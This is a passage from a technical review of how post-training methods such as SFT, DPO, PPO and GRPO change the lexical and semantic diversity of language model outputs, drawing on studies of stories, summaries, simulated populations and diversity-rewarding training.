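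Temperature can also reverse a comparison between tasks. Janiak and colleagues compared the diversity of answers to instructions like those in training with the diversity of Reddit post summaries. They tested the SFT model, its four preference-tuned versions, and a system that used a reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT answers. At a temperature of 0.1, all six systems had more varied summaries than answers to instructions, by 0.05 to 0.08 on the combined score. At 1.0, all six had less varied summaries, by 0.05 to 0.11. A finding that one task allows more variety than another may therefore not hold at other temperatures.

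### Repetition and length

The Olmo 3 base model's EAD of 0.234 on stories implies that at least about 60 per cent of the three-token sequences in a typical set of 16 stories repeat other sequences in the set. EAD is the average of five scores, for n-grams of lengths 1 to 5, so the five scores add up to 1.17. Apart from small effects at the end of each output, the scores can't fall as n-grams get longer, because every distinct pair of tokens belongs to at least one distinct triple. The scores for lengths 3, 4 and 5 are therefore the three highest, so the score for length 3 can be at most a third of the total, or 0.39.

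Most of this repetition was probably inside individual stories, as it would be if the base model fell into loops. If it came mainly from near-copies of the same story, the embeddings would lie close together and the Vendi Score would be low, but the base model's stories scored far higher than the tuned models' stories. This is an inference from two of their scores, because Karouzos and colleagues did not measure repetition within outputs. Standard passages that appeared in many otherwise different stories could also have contributed.

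Other scores fit the same explanation. Vocabulary widened most at SFT, which trains a model on answers that end. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and gained much less. The base model's score on stories rose at its recommended settings, as expected if the lower temperature encouraged loops.

The change in EAD also varied with output length. In the final Think model, EAD rose by 0.41 to 0.57 on the three tasks with the longest outputs, which averaged more than 700 words. Outputs averaged under 230 words on all five tasks where EAD fell. A longer output gives a model more chances to repeat itself. Length doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because EAD also rose on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and on TruthfulQA, where outputs averaged under 150 words.

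Karouzos and colleagues argue that output length doesn't explain their diversity results. They note that answers to school maths problems and TruthfulQA questions are about equally long (137 and 142 words) but have Sentence-BERT distances of 0.13 and 0.26, so length doesn't determine variety in meaning across tasks. But they averaged each task's length over all 13 models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether base models wrote longer outputs than tuned ones, or whether length affected EAD.

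Loops and length explain part of the widening between the Olmo 3 base model and its tuned versions. They are much less likely to explain the widening at the DPO step in Olmo 3 Instruct and in the earlier OLMo, because both models had already been through SFT. They also do not easily explain the results of Guo and colleagues, because a loop within one story has almost no effect on the n-grams they sample. A few looping stories could still affect the results if they ran far longer than the rest, because longer stories supply more of the sample.

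In Kirk and colleagues' study, length bias works in the other direction, because EAD corrects very little for length with only 16 short summaries. If their PPO model wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, some of the reported loss of lexical diversity may come from this bias. The bias can't explain the fall in Sentence-BERT distance, which isn't based on word counts.

### Preference method

Even on Reddit summaries, Kirk and colleagues used PPO, while Karouzos and colleagues studied a model tuned with DPO. The algorithm might therefore explain why wording narrowed in one case and widened slightly in the other. Janiak and colleagues compare the algorithms more directly, because their PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models all start from the same SFT model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and averaged three scores: EAD, a Sentence-BERT score, and an entailment-based version of NLI diversity.

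The combined score was similar for all methods, but Sentence-BERT distance on its own fell relative to the SFT model under every method except ORPO. PPO and DPO both reduced semantic diversity, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain why studies disagree about content. ORPO may preserve more variety because its training objective includes continued SFT. Janiak and colleagues found that it also resembled the SFT model in other ways, such as how concise its answers were.

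The combined score can stay level while its components change in opposite directions. If Sentence-BERT distance falls by 0.06 and the average of the three scores doesn't change, the other two must rise by a total of 0.06. That rise could be in wording, NLI diversity, or both. The averaged result is therefore consistent with wording becoming more varied while meaning becomes less varied, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

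The comparison is limited because the SFT model was trained only on general instructions, while the preference data also included safety examples. The tuned models therefore differ from the SFT model in the subject matter of their training as well as the method. The different penalties also limit the comparison, with a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.4 for PPO. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences in the combined score may be small because the models were trained only on instructions. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues, who found no clear differences in early tests of instruction-following models.

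### Two model families, one design

Sumita and colleagues provide evidence that the pattern can depend on the model. They tested LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters, on Japanese-to-English translation, news summaries, stories and dialogue. For each task, they sampled ten outputs for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. They measured diversity of wording with Self-BLEU and diversity of meaning with the distance between embeddings from a recent model, Qwen3-Embedding.

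The researchers report no diversity values for the base and aligned models, but readers can work out which of the two is more diverse for translation and summaries. The researchers plotted quality against diversity for each model at 11 temperatures and calculated the area that the points cover beyond a reference corner. The corner's coordinates are the lower of the two models' diversity scores at temperature 1 and the lower of their quality scores. A model's area is above zero only if at least one of its points is higher than the corner on both quality and diversity.

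For Qwen 2.5, the base model had higher quality than the aligned model on both tasks, but its area for lexical diversity was 0.00. At temperature 1, the base model's quality was above the corner's, so its lexical diversity can't have been. The corner's diversity must therefore be the base model's own, which means the aligned model's wording was at least as varied. The base model's area for semantic diversity was positive on both tasks, which indicates that its outputs were more varied in meaning than the aligned model's.

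For LLaMA 2, quality generally improved as the researchers replaced base layers with aligned ones, which suggests that the aligned model had better quality. If so, the corner's quality was the base model's at temperature 1. The base model could then gain area only at lower temperatures, where its quality might be slightly higher but its diversity would be lower. It still gained area for both kinds of diversity on both tasks, which is possible only if the corner's diversity was well below the base model's at temperature 1. The aligned model was therefore less diverse in both wording and meaning.

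With the same prompts, sampling and measures, LLaMA 2 narrowed in both wording and meaning, while Qwen 2.5 narrowed only in meaning. The LLaMA 2 result agrees with Mohammadi's finding that the chat version repeated more of the same words across its outputs. The Qwen 2.5 result shows that meaning can narrow without wording narrowing at a temperature of 1. This result probably doesn't depend on base-model loops, because Self-BLEU largely ignores repetition inside a single output.

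The researchers gave every model plain-text prompts, without the chat format used to train the aligned models. They think this is probably why aligned Qwen 2.5 produced worse translations and summaries than its base model. The unfamiliar format may also explain some of its variety in wording. The models also went through different post-training procedures, so the difference between the families can't be attributed to preference tuning specifically.

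### Combining layers from two models

Sumita and colleagues also investigated whether lexical and semantic diversity depend on different layers of a model. Layers process text in sequence, each transforming the output of the one before. LLaMA 2 has 32 layers at this size, and Qwen 2.5 has 28. Earlier research on LLaMA 2 had linked the lower layers, those nearest the input, with the meanings of individual words and the higher layers with predicting the next token. Sumita and colleagues hypothesised that lexical diversity depends more on the lower layers and semantic diversity more on the higher ones.

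One study built hybrids that took layers 1 to i from the aligned model and the remaining layers from the base model, for every possible i. This gave 31 hybrids of LLaMA 2 and 27 of Qwen 2.5, with no further training. Under the study's hypothesis, the hybrids should keep much of the base model's variety in meaning.

As i increased, semantic diversity generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's, and nearly all hybrids had higher semantic diversity than the aligned model. But on many tasks, some hybrids had higher lexical diversity than both original models. The number of such hybrids ranged from 2 for LLaMA 2 dialogue to 25 for LLaMA 2 stories. Lexical and semantic diversity can therefore change separately, even when researchers change only the mix of layers.

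The researchers then reversed the order, taking the lower layers from the base model and the higher layers from the aligned one. The original order gave significantly higher lexical diversity at 27 to 30 of the 31 split points in LLaMA 2, depending on the task. In Qwen 2.5, it did so at 22 to 26 of the 27 split points on three tasks, but at only 9 on translation. Sumita and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with their hypothesis.

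The evidence that lexical and semantic diversity have separate sources is weaker than it looks, because at the same split point, hybrids in the two orders contain different numbers of layers from each model. When LLaMA 2 is split after layer 8, the original order has 8 aligned layers and the reversed order has 24. This difference can't fully explain the lexical results, because the original order did better on lexical diversity at almost every split point, including most of those where it had more aligned layers. But on semantic diversity, both orders gave results closer to the base model as they took more layers from it, which would also happen if every layer contributed a little.

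The hybrids' high lexical diversity is also hard to explain by location alone. If the lower layers determined variety in wording, a hybrid with the aligned model's lower layers should be about as varied as the aligned model, not more varied than both originals. The base model's higher layers may receive unfamiliar inputs from the aligned layers and predict the next word with less certainty, which would make the wording more varied. The hybrids combined diversity and quality well on translation and summaries, so they weren't producing nonsense there. Sumita and colleagues didn't measure quality on stories, the task where the most hybrids exceeded both originals in lexical diversity.

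In the original order, the hybrid also takes the component that turns words into numbers from the aligned model, and the component that turns the final numbers into word probabilities from the base model. Reversing the order swaps these components as well as the layers, so either one could cause an effect on wording. Sumita and colleagues suggest a finer test that would replace a fixed number of layers at different depths, which would separate the effect of the aligned layers' position from that of their number.

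## Whether content or only style has collapsed

After tuning, variety in wording and variety in meaning can each rise or fall, so a study can report any of four combinations. Each combination supports a different conclusion, but researchers first need to rule out a rival explanation for it.

| Wording | Meaning | What the pattern supports | What it leaves open | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
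| Narrower | Steady or wider | The model phrases things more uniformly | Whether a particular view or plot has gone | Longer outputs lower the n-gram score, or errors keep the meaning score up |
| Wider | Narrower | The model paraphrases fewer ideas | Whether the missing ideas were any good | The less-tuned model loops, or a uniform tone draws embeddings together |
| Narrower | Narrower | Outputs are more alike | Which loss caused the other | The tuned model makes fewer mistakes |
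| Wider | Wider | Outputs differ more | Whether the extra variety is useful | Some outputs are incoherent or off topic |

A collapse of style alone best fits results where wording becomes less varied but meaning does not. But a semantic diversity score can stay steady or even rise when a particular opinion disappears. Suppose an SFT model gives 16 answers, split 13, 2 and 1 among three opinions. The effective number of opinions, the exponential of the entropy, is 1.83. If the tuned model splits its answers evenly between the two most common opinions, the effective number rises to 2, although one opinion has been lost. Effective semantic diversity, a separate metric, can also rise just because more outputs pass its quality test.

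If a model's outputs vary more in wording but less in meaning after preference tuning, this suggests that the model is restating a few ideas, unless repetition loops or a shared tone explain the scores.

When lexical and semantic diversity scores both fall, they can't show whether the loss began in content or in style. A model that drops three of its four plots will probably also use a smaller vocabulary across its stories, while one that keeps all four but tells each in the same format will score lower on embedding-based diversity. Labelling the plots and comparing wording only among stories that share one would separate the two cases. If those stories vary in wording as much as they did before tuning, the loss is in the range of plots.

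Ordinary preference tuning seldom widens both. Training that rewards variety can, and the result then means little without a test of quality.

All these scores compare one output with another, so they don't measure variety within a single answer. The best-known defence of tuned models relies on that kind of variety.

### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning mostly removes poor material and combines the useful remainder into one longer answer. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where a model's separate samples give different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer lays out the range of reasonable views.

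One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on questions that have several defensible answers. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice on managing time. The study also gave the base model a prompt with three example answers in an assistant's style, which improves its replies without further training. Each model answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.5.

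As usual, the chat model's answers were less varied than the base model's. The researchers reduced each answer to its set of word stems and calculated the share that two answers have in common. This overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the disputed questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long on the disputed questions and nearly four times as long on the others. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5, against 2.2 and 3.1 for the base model's answers.

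One study paired each chat answer with five base answers to the same question to find out what content tuning had removed. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. If tuning had suppressed useful content, many pairs would combine low coverage with high helpfulness. Instead, GPT-4 usually rated a base answer as unhelpful when the chat answer left out most of it. When the base model had example answers in its prompt, it wrote better replies, and the chat model covered more of their content.

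They then used GPT-4 again to sort the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were either "yes" or "no". The chat model answered "both" much more often, and its five answers to a question usually agreed. If a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, the entropy of its stances is 0.67. If a chat model sets out both sides in all five answers, its entropy is 0, even though a person who reads only one answer learns more from the chat model.

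This is good evidence that scores across samples can overstate a loss for questions of this kind, but weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost. GPT-4 has itself been through preference tuning, so it may favour the same kinds of answers that tuning does, and might give a low rating to a rough base answer that makes an unusual but valuable point. Lake and colleagues reviewed a small sample of its ratings by hand and generally agreed with the ordering. The label "both" also doesn't record which arguments an answer gives for each side, so five balanced answers could repeat the same two arguments.

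A further experiment tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model. The base model's prompt included examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the target answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of its five attempts overlapped with a chat answer by 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. These results support the view that tuning adds little to what the base model can already write, but the experiment doesn't test how much tuning removes.

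The study's claims cover only two sets of English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It warns against taking the results as evidence that models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. The type of task is a more basic limit. An answer about time management can list six methods, but a story has to settle on one setting and one ending, and it cannot include the plots of fifteen other stories.

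### Labelled stories

Labeling each story's content is a way to measure diversity without word counts or embedding distances. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a judge model, Qwen3-30B, gave each story one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, type of world and imagery. The score is the entropy of the labels across stories, averaged over the eight attributes. Two stories set in the same village get the same location label even if they are worded differently.

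The drop in entropy from base to instruction-tuned models could have come from any post-training stage. To investigate, the researchers pretrained their own models in three sizes and post-trained them with SFT alone. They also tested a variant of SFT designed to preserve variety of content.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Protected SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
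| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

If these entropies are in bits, like the paper's figures for story topics, 8.56 corresponds to about 380 equally likely labels and 6.88 to about 120. Story content therefore narrowed a great deal without any preference data.

The researchers then built sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics and trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on each. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the model's stories followed the variety in its training set. This makes the two-teacher explanation for Olmo 3 more plausible, because it shows that narrow examples can cause narrow content.

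Annotation-anchored training, the protected version, separates the choice of content from the writing. During pretraining, each passage is preceded by short tags for features such as topic and location. During SFT, the model learns to write the answer that goes with a set of tags, but training doesn't correct its choice of tags, so the spread of tags from pretraining survives. When answering a request, the model writes tags first and then text to match. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, and average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.4 points of those after ordinary SFT. When the model skipped the tags, its entropy was only 7.01, so the variety was still available after training, but the model needed to write tags first to use it.

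Preference tuning is easier to isolate in Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers had produced from prompts, and 100 from a self-publishing site. They cut each story off at four points and had the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue it after each stage of training. They measured three properties of the continuations:

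- The evenness of thematic movement. They embedded each sentence, measured the jump from one sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their mean. A story that dwells on one subject and then changes abruptly scores high.
- The share of sentences that a classifier labelled as conflict, surprise or curiosity, or neutral.
- The spread of style between stories, from embeddings designed to respond to style and not to content.

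The human endings of *New Yorker* stories had an unevenness of 0.105. Unevenness was 8 per cent lower in the base model's continuations, 15 per cent lower in the SFT model's and 22 per cent lower in the DPO model's, and it did not fall further after RLVR. Emotionally charged sentences became rarer and neutral ones more common. The difference in style between continuations of the three collections fell by over 90 per cent from the human level, so the final model continued literary and amateur stories in nearly the same style.

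The DPO step matters most here because the SFT and DPO models received the same prompt format, while the step from base to SFT also changed the format. DPO accounts for about 7 of the 22 points, and the SFT and DPO models both write coherent prose, so it is hard to attribute the change to the removal of nonsense. It is less clear that content narrowed. Evenness of movement is a property of each story, and a model could pace every story alike while varying the subjects widely. A lower share of charged sentences is a shift in the average story, which needn't make the stories more alike.

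Emotional arc, the course of feeling over a story, is closer to plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tracks emotional arc and type of opening, and reports that both collapsed even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. For instance, if the reward slightly favours hopeful endings, a technique that preserves varied vocabulary would not stop those endings from dominating.

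### Simulated populations

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured variety in models' choices instead of in their prose. They asked each model for the six-digit code of the colour it most associates with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each model answered as 150 simulated people, twice per word for each person.

The measure uses the perceptual distance ΔE between two colours. It compares the distance between one person's two answers (internal) with the distance between different people's answers (population), and averages over the simulated people:

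heterogeneity = average of |ΔE internal − ΔE population| / √2

If every simulated person draws from the same range of colours, two answers from one person differ about as much as answers from two people, and the score is near 0. If each person's two answers differ by 2 and different people's answers differ by 30, the score is 28/√2, or about 19.8. Human participants scored 15.82.

A second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, for ten animals and ten US politicians. A clustering model estimated the probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of each word. For human participants, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

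Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with one preference-tuned model and one without preference tuning. Most models varied much less than people on both tasks. The preference-tuned models usually varied less than their partners, though the Gemma pair was an exception at some settings. In regressions, preference tuning lowered the colour score by 0.495 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079.

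Neither measure uses an embedding or judge model, so the direction of the result is hard to dismiss. The fall of 0.495 is modest, at about 3 per cent of the human colour score, so most of the shortfall between models and people existed before preference tuning. The pairs are also imperfect. Zephyr, one of the tuned models, is paired with Mistral-Instruct but was tuned from a different SFT model, so the two also differ in their SFT examples. Only three pairs remained in the colour task, because the researchers dropped the Llama 2 and Tulu models without preference tuning, which gave too many invalid answers.

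The measure also responds to noise. Unrelated or scrambled sentences at the start of the prompt raised variety more than descriptions of a person's age, home town and occupation did. The models' concepts of politicians also didn't vary more than their concepts of animals, whereas people's do. Some of the variety that tuning removed may therefore have been random scatter, unlike the differences between people.

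### Answers that fall into one cluster

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports that 40 per cent of TruthfulQA questions produced a "single semantic cluster" from ten sampled answers. Two answers join the same cluster if the pairs of adjacent letters they contain overlap by at least 0.4, so the figure measures similarity of wording and is not direct evidence of lost content.

Other clustering methods gave very different rates. With embeddings, 79 per cent of questions had a single cluster. Mutual entailment, tested on 200 questions, gave 6 to 9 per cent depending on the size of the inference model, compared with 28.5 per cent for letter pairs on the same questions. Liu argues that entailment separates answers that agree but add different details, which is a known weakness of the test. For 322 of the 790 questions, the answers formed several clusters by letter pairs but only one by embeddings.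 If the embeddings are right, those answers varied in wording but not in meaning.

The paper's threshold checks cast doubt on its single-cluster rates. Two answers merge when their similarity reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold should make single clusters rarer. But Liu reports that the rate rose from 60 to 92 per cent as the embedding threshold went up from 0.80 to 0.90. In another check, on a different model, the rate fell from 94 to 14 per cent over the same range. In the checks on letter pairs, the rate also rose with the threshold, from 28 per cent at 0.3 to 55 per cent at 0.5.

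The comparison of Qwen3-14B with its base model is more robust because it used the same measure for both. The base model's answers formed a single cluster on 1 per cent of 200 questions, and the instruction-tuned model's did so on 28.5 per cent. But answers were limited to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, the tuned model's rate fell from 32 to 10 per cent when the limit rose to 100 tokens.

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, based on the stages of Zephyr. The single-cluster rate rose from 0 of 200 questions in the base model to 3 (1.5 per cent) after SFT and 8 (4 per cent) after DPO. But the average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each step, so by that measure SFT contributed about as much as DPO. In Tülu 3, the average fell after SFT and then rose after DPO and RLVR.

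A single cluster on TruthfulQA may not be a loss. One of the questions that reliably got one answer asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass harmlessly through the body, so nothing of value is lost when ten answers agree on this. Liu's concern is that some methods detect unreliable answers by checking whether repeated samples disagree, and those methods fail when a model repeats the same mistake ten times.

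### Stories and the style-only reading

If only style has collapsed, a fall in semantic diversity has two possible explanations. The tuned model may combine several answers into one response, or it may have stopped giving bad answers. Combining answers can't explain the story results or the colour choices, because a story has one setting and a colour question takes one colour code.

Dropping bad answers could explain part of these results. Base models write some stories that wander off the subject, and a judge that must describe each story in one word will give them varied labels. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from real narrowing on tasks with checkable answers, but no program can check a story. Two of the results are hard to explain this way. In the experiment with 5, 14 and 48 topics, every model had the same kind of training, and the stories still narrowed in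 line with the examples. In OLMo 32B, variation fell again between SFT and DPO, when the model was already writing fluently.

For stories, the claim that only style has collapsed fails because emotional arcs, which belong to the plot on any definition, have narrowed too. Names and locations are weaker evidence because they are arguably surface details, and two stories with different settings may be the same story. The average over eight attributes doesn't show whether genre and narrative structure narrowed as much as names did. For requests for information or advice, the claim remains a reasonable reading, at least for the models that Lake and colleagues tested.

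It is harder to say how much of the loss in stories is due to preference tuning. The label study found a large loss after SFT alone. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line that Karouzos and colleagues tested, stories also lost much more variety of meaning before DPO than during it. In *Narrative Flattening*, by contrast, SFT and DPO evened out thematic movement by about the same amount.

### Judges that are themselves models

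The claim that content has collapsed depends heavily on labels that other models assigned. Errors in these labels matter only if they affect base and tuned stories differently. If a judge model confuses "forest" with "woods" equally often in both, the entropy of both rises and most of the gap remains. If it labels rough stories erratically and polished ones consistently, it exaggerates the loss. It could also understate the loss by giving the same stock label to every unfamiliar kind of story.

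There are partial checks on both the judge and the emotion classifier. The training sets with 5, 14 and 48 topics came with known labels, and the judge's labels for the models' stories became more varied as the sets did, which wouldn't have happened if its labels were arbitrary. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared their emotion classifier with human annotators and found agreement of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that it misses emotionally charged sentences about as often in human text as in model text, which would shrink the gaps they measured. The judge in the label study has been checked less, and it is a single model from the same developer as one of the two model families it assessed.

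Other evidence doesn't depend on a judge. The distance between colour codes can be calculated with a formula, and Mohammadi counts the ages and nationalities of invented customers. Both measures suggest that content is less varied after tuning, so the effect is unlikely to come from the judges. They can't confirm the size of the effect in stories, because the tasks are much simpler and the models have 7 billion parameters.

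### A narrow default and a lost ability

Nearly all these studies sample what a model does when nobody asks for anything in particular. A model that sets its stories in the same village by default may still write a good story set in Baghdad on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse from a loss of steerability, which is the ability to adopt a stated perspective when told to.

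One study trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two options, which expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism, and the training always favoured one side. The study used SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. After SFT on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt told them to. They kept this ability longer in free writing, where some models could still argue for a view that they no longer picked from a list.

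Refusal accounted for little of this. In most failures, the model also could no longer tell which option expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which option matched a description. This restored much of their steerability and left most of their default behaviour unchanged. The models may have retained the views but lost the ability to express them when instructed, although the extra training could instead have taught them the distinction again.

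The training was deliberately one-sided, and real post-training mixes many aims, so the losses in released models are probably smaller. The distinction still matters to users. Someone who knows which view or setting they want can ask for it and may lose little, while someone who wants the model to suggest possibilities depends on its default output. Asking for several different stories at once, as the label study did, helps only partly.

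### Rewarding variety

When developers add variety to the reward during training, how they measure it matters a great deal. Suppose the reward includes the share of distinct n-grams. The three wordings of one lost-dog story scored higher on that measure than the three different events in similar words, so the reward would push a model towards rewording one story instead of telling three different ones. Its score would rise while its plots became no more varied, or even less so.

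The results in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) show the danger. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further on 10,000 real user prompts. Their baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows the number of answers to a prompt that differ in meaning, the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests quality with a model judge.

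| Further training | Distinct meanings | Distinct 4-grams | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 93.2% | 45.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

In one comparison, GRPO cut the number of distinct meanings by 61 per cent while the share of distinct 4-grams fell by only about one point, so a developer tracking only wording would have seen almost no change. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, GRPO reduced distinct meanings from 2.95 to 2.31 but raised distinct 4-grams from 91.7 to 94.6 per cent. These results are also some of the clearest evidence on preference training itself, because only training against a reward model changed between the two measurements.

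Of the other methods, GRPO-Unlikeliness gives more reward to answers to which the model assigns a low probability. An answer can be improbable because of odd phrasing, which may be why the method recovered less variety of meaning. DivPO, a form of DPO, uses the most unusual high-quality answer as the preferred one and the least unusual answer as the rejected one.

Darling, the paper's own method, uses a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is this score multiplied by its quality score. Suppose a model writes four jokes, each with a quality score of 0.9, and two of them make the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two jokes keep a reward of 0.9. The average is 0.75, so training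 makes the repeated pun less likely and the other jokes more likely. Plain GRPO would reward all four equally and leave their probabilities unchanged. Because the scores are multiplied, a nonsensical answer with a quality score near zero gets almost no reward, however unusual it is.

Darling restored the variety that GRPO removed and also gave better answers, but it started from an instruction-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could recover variety lost in earlier post-training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts from the base model. It continues pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing before applying reinforcement learning that rewards diversity, on the reasoning that reinforcement learning can only draw on what the base model can write.

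The score for distinct meanings needs some caution because it comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in Darling's reward. A model could therefore learn to write answers that both classifiers label as distinct but people would not. The win rates don't have this problem because they come from other judges.

In one published example, a user asked Llama 3.3 for a single place to shop for a leather wallet, with no reasons given. The model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but it included reasons each time.
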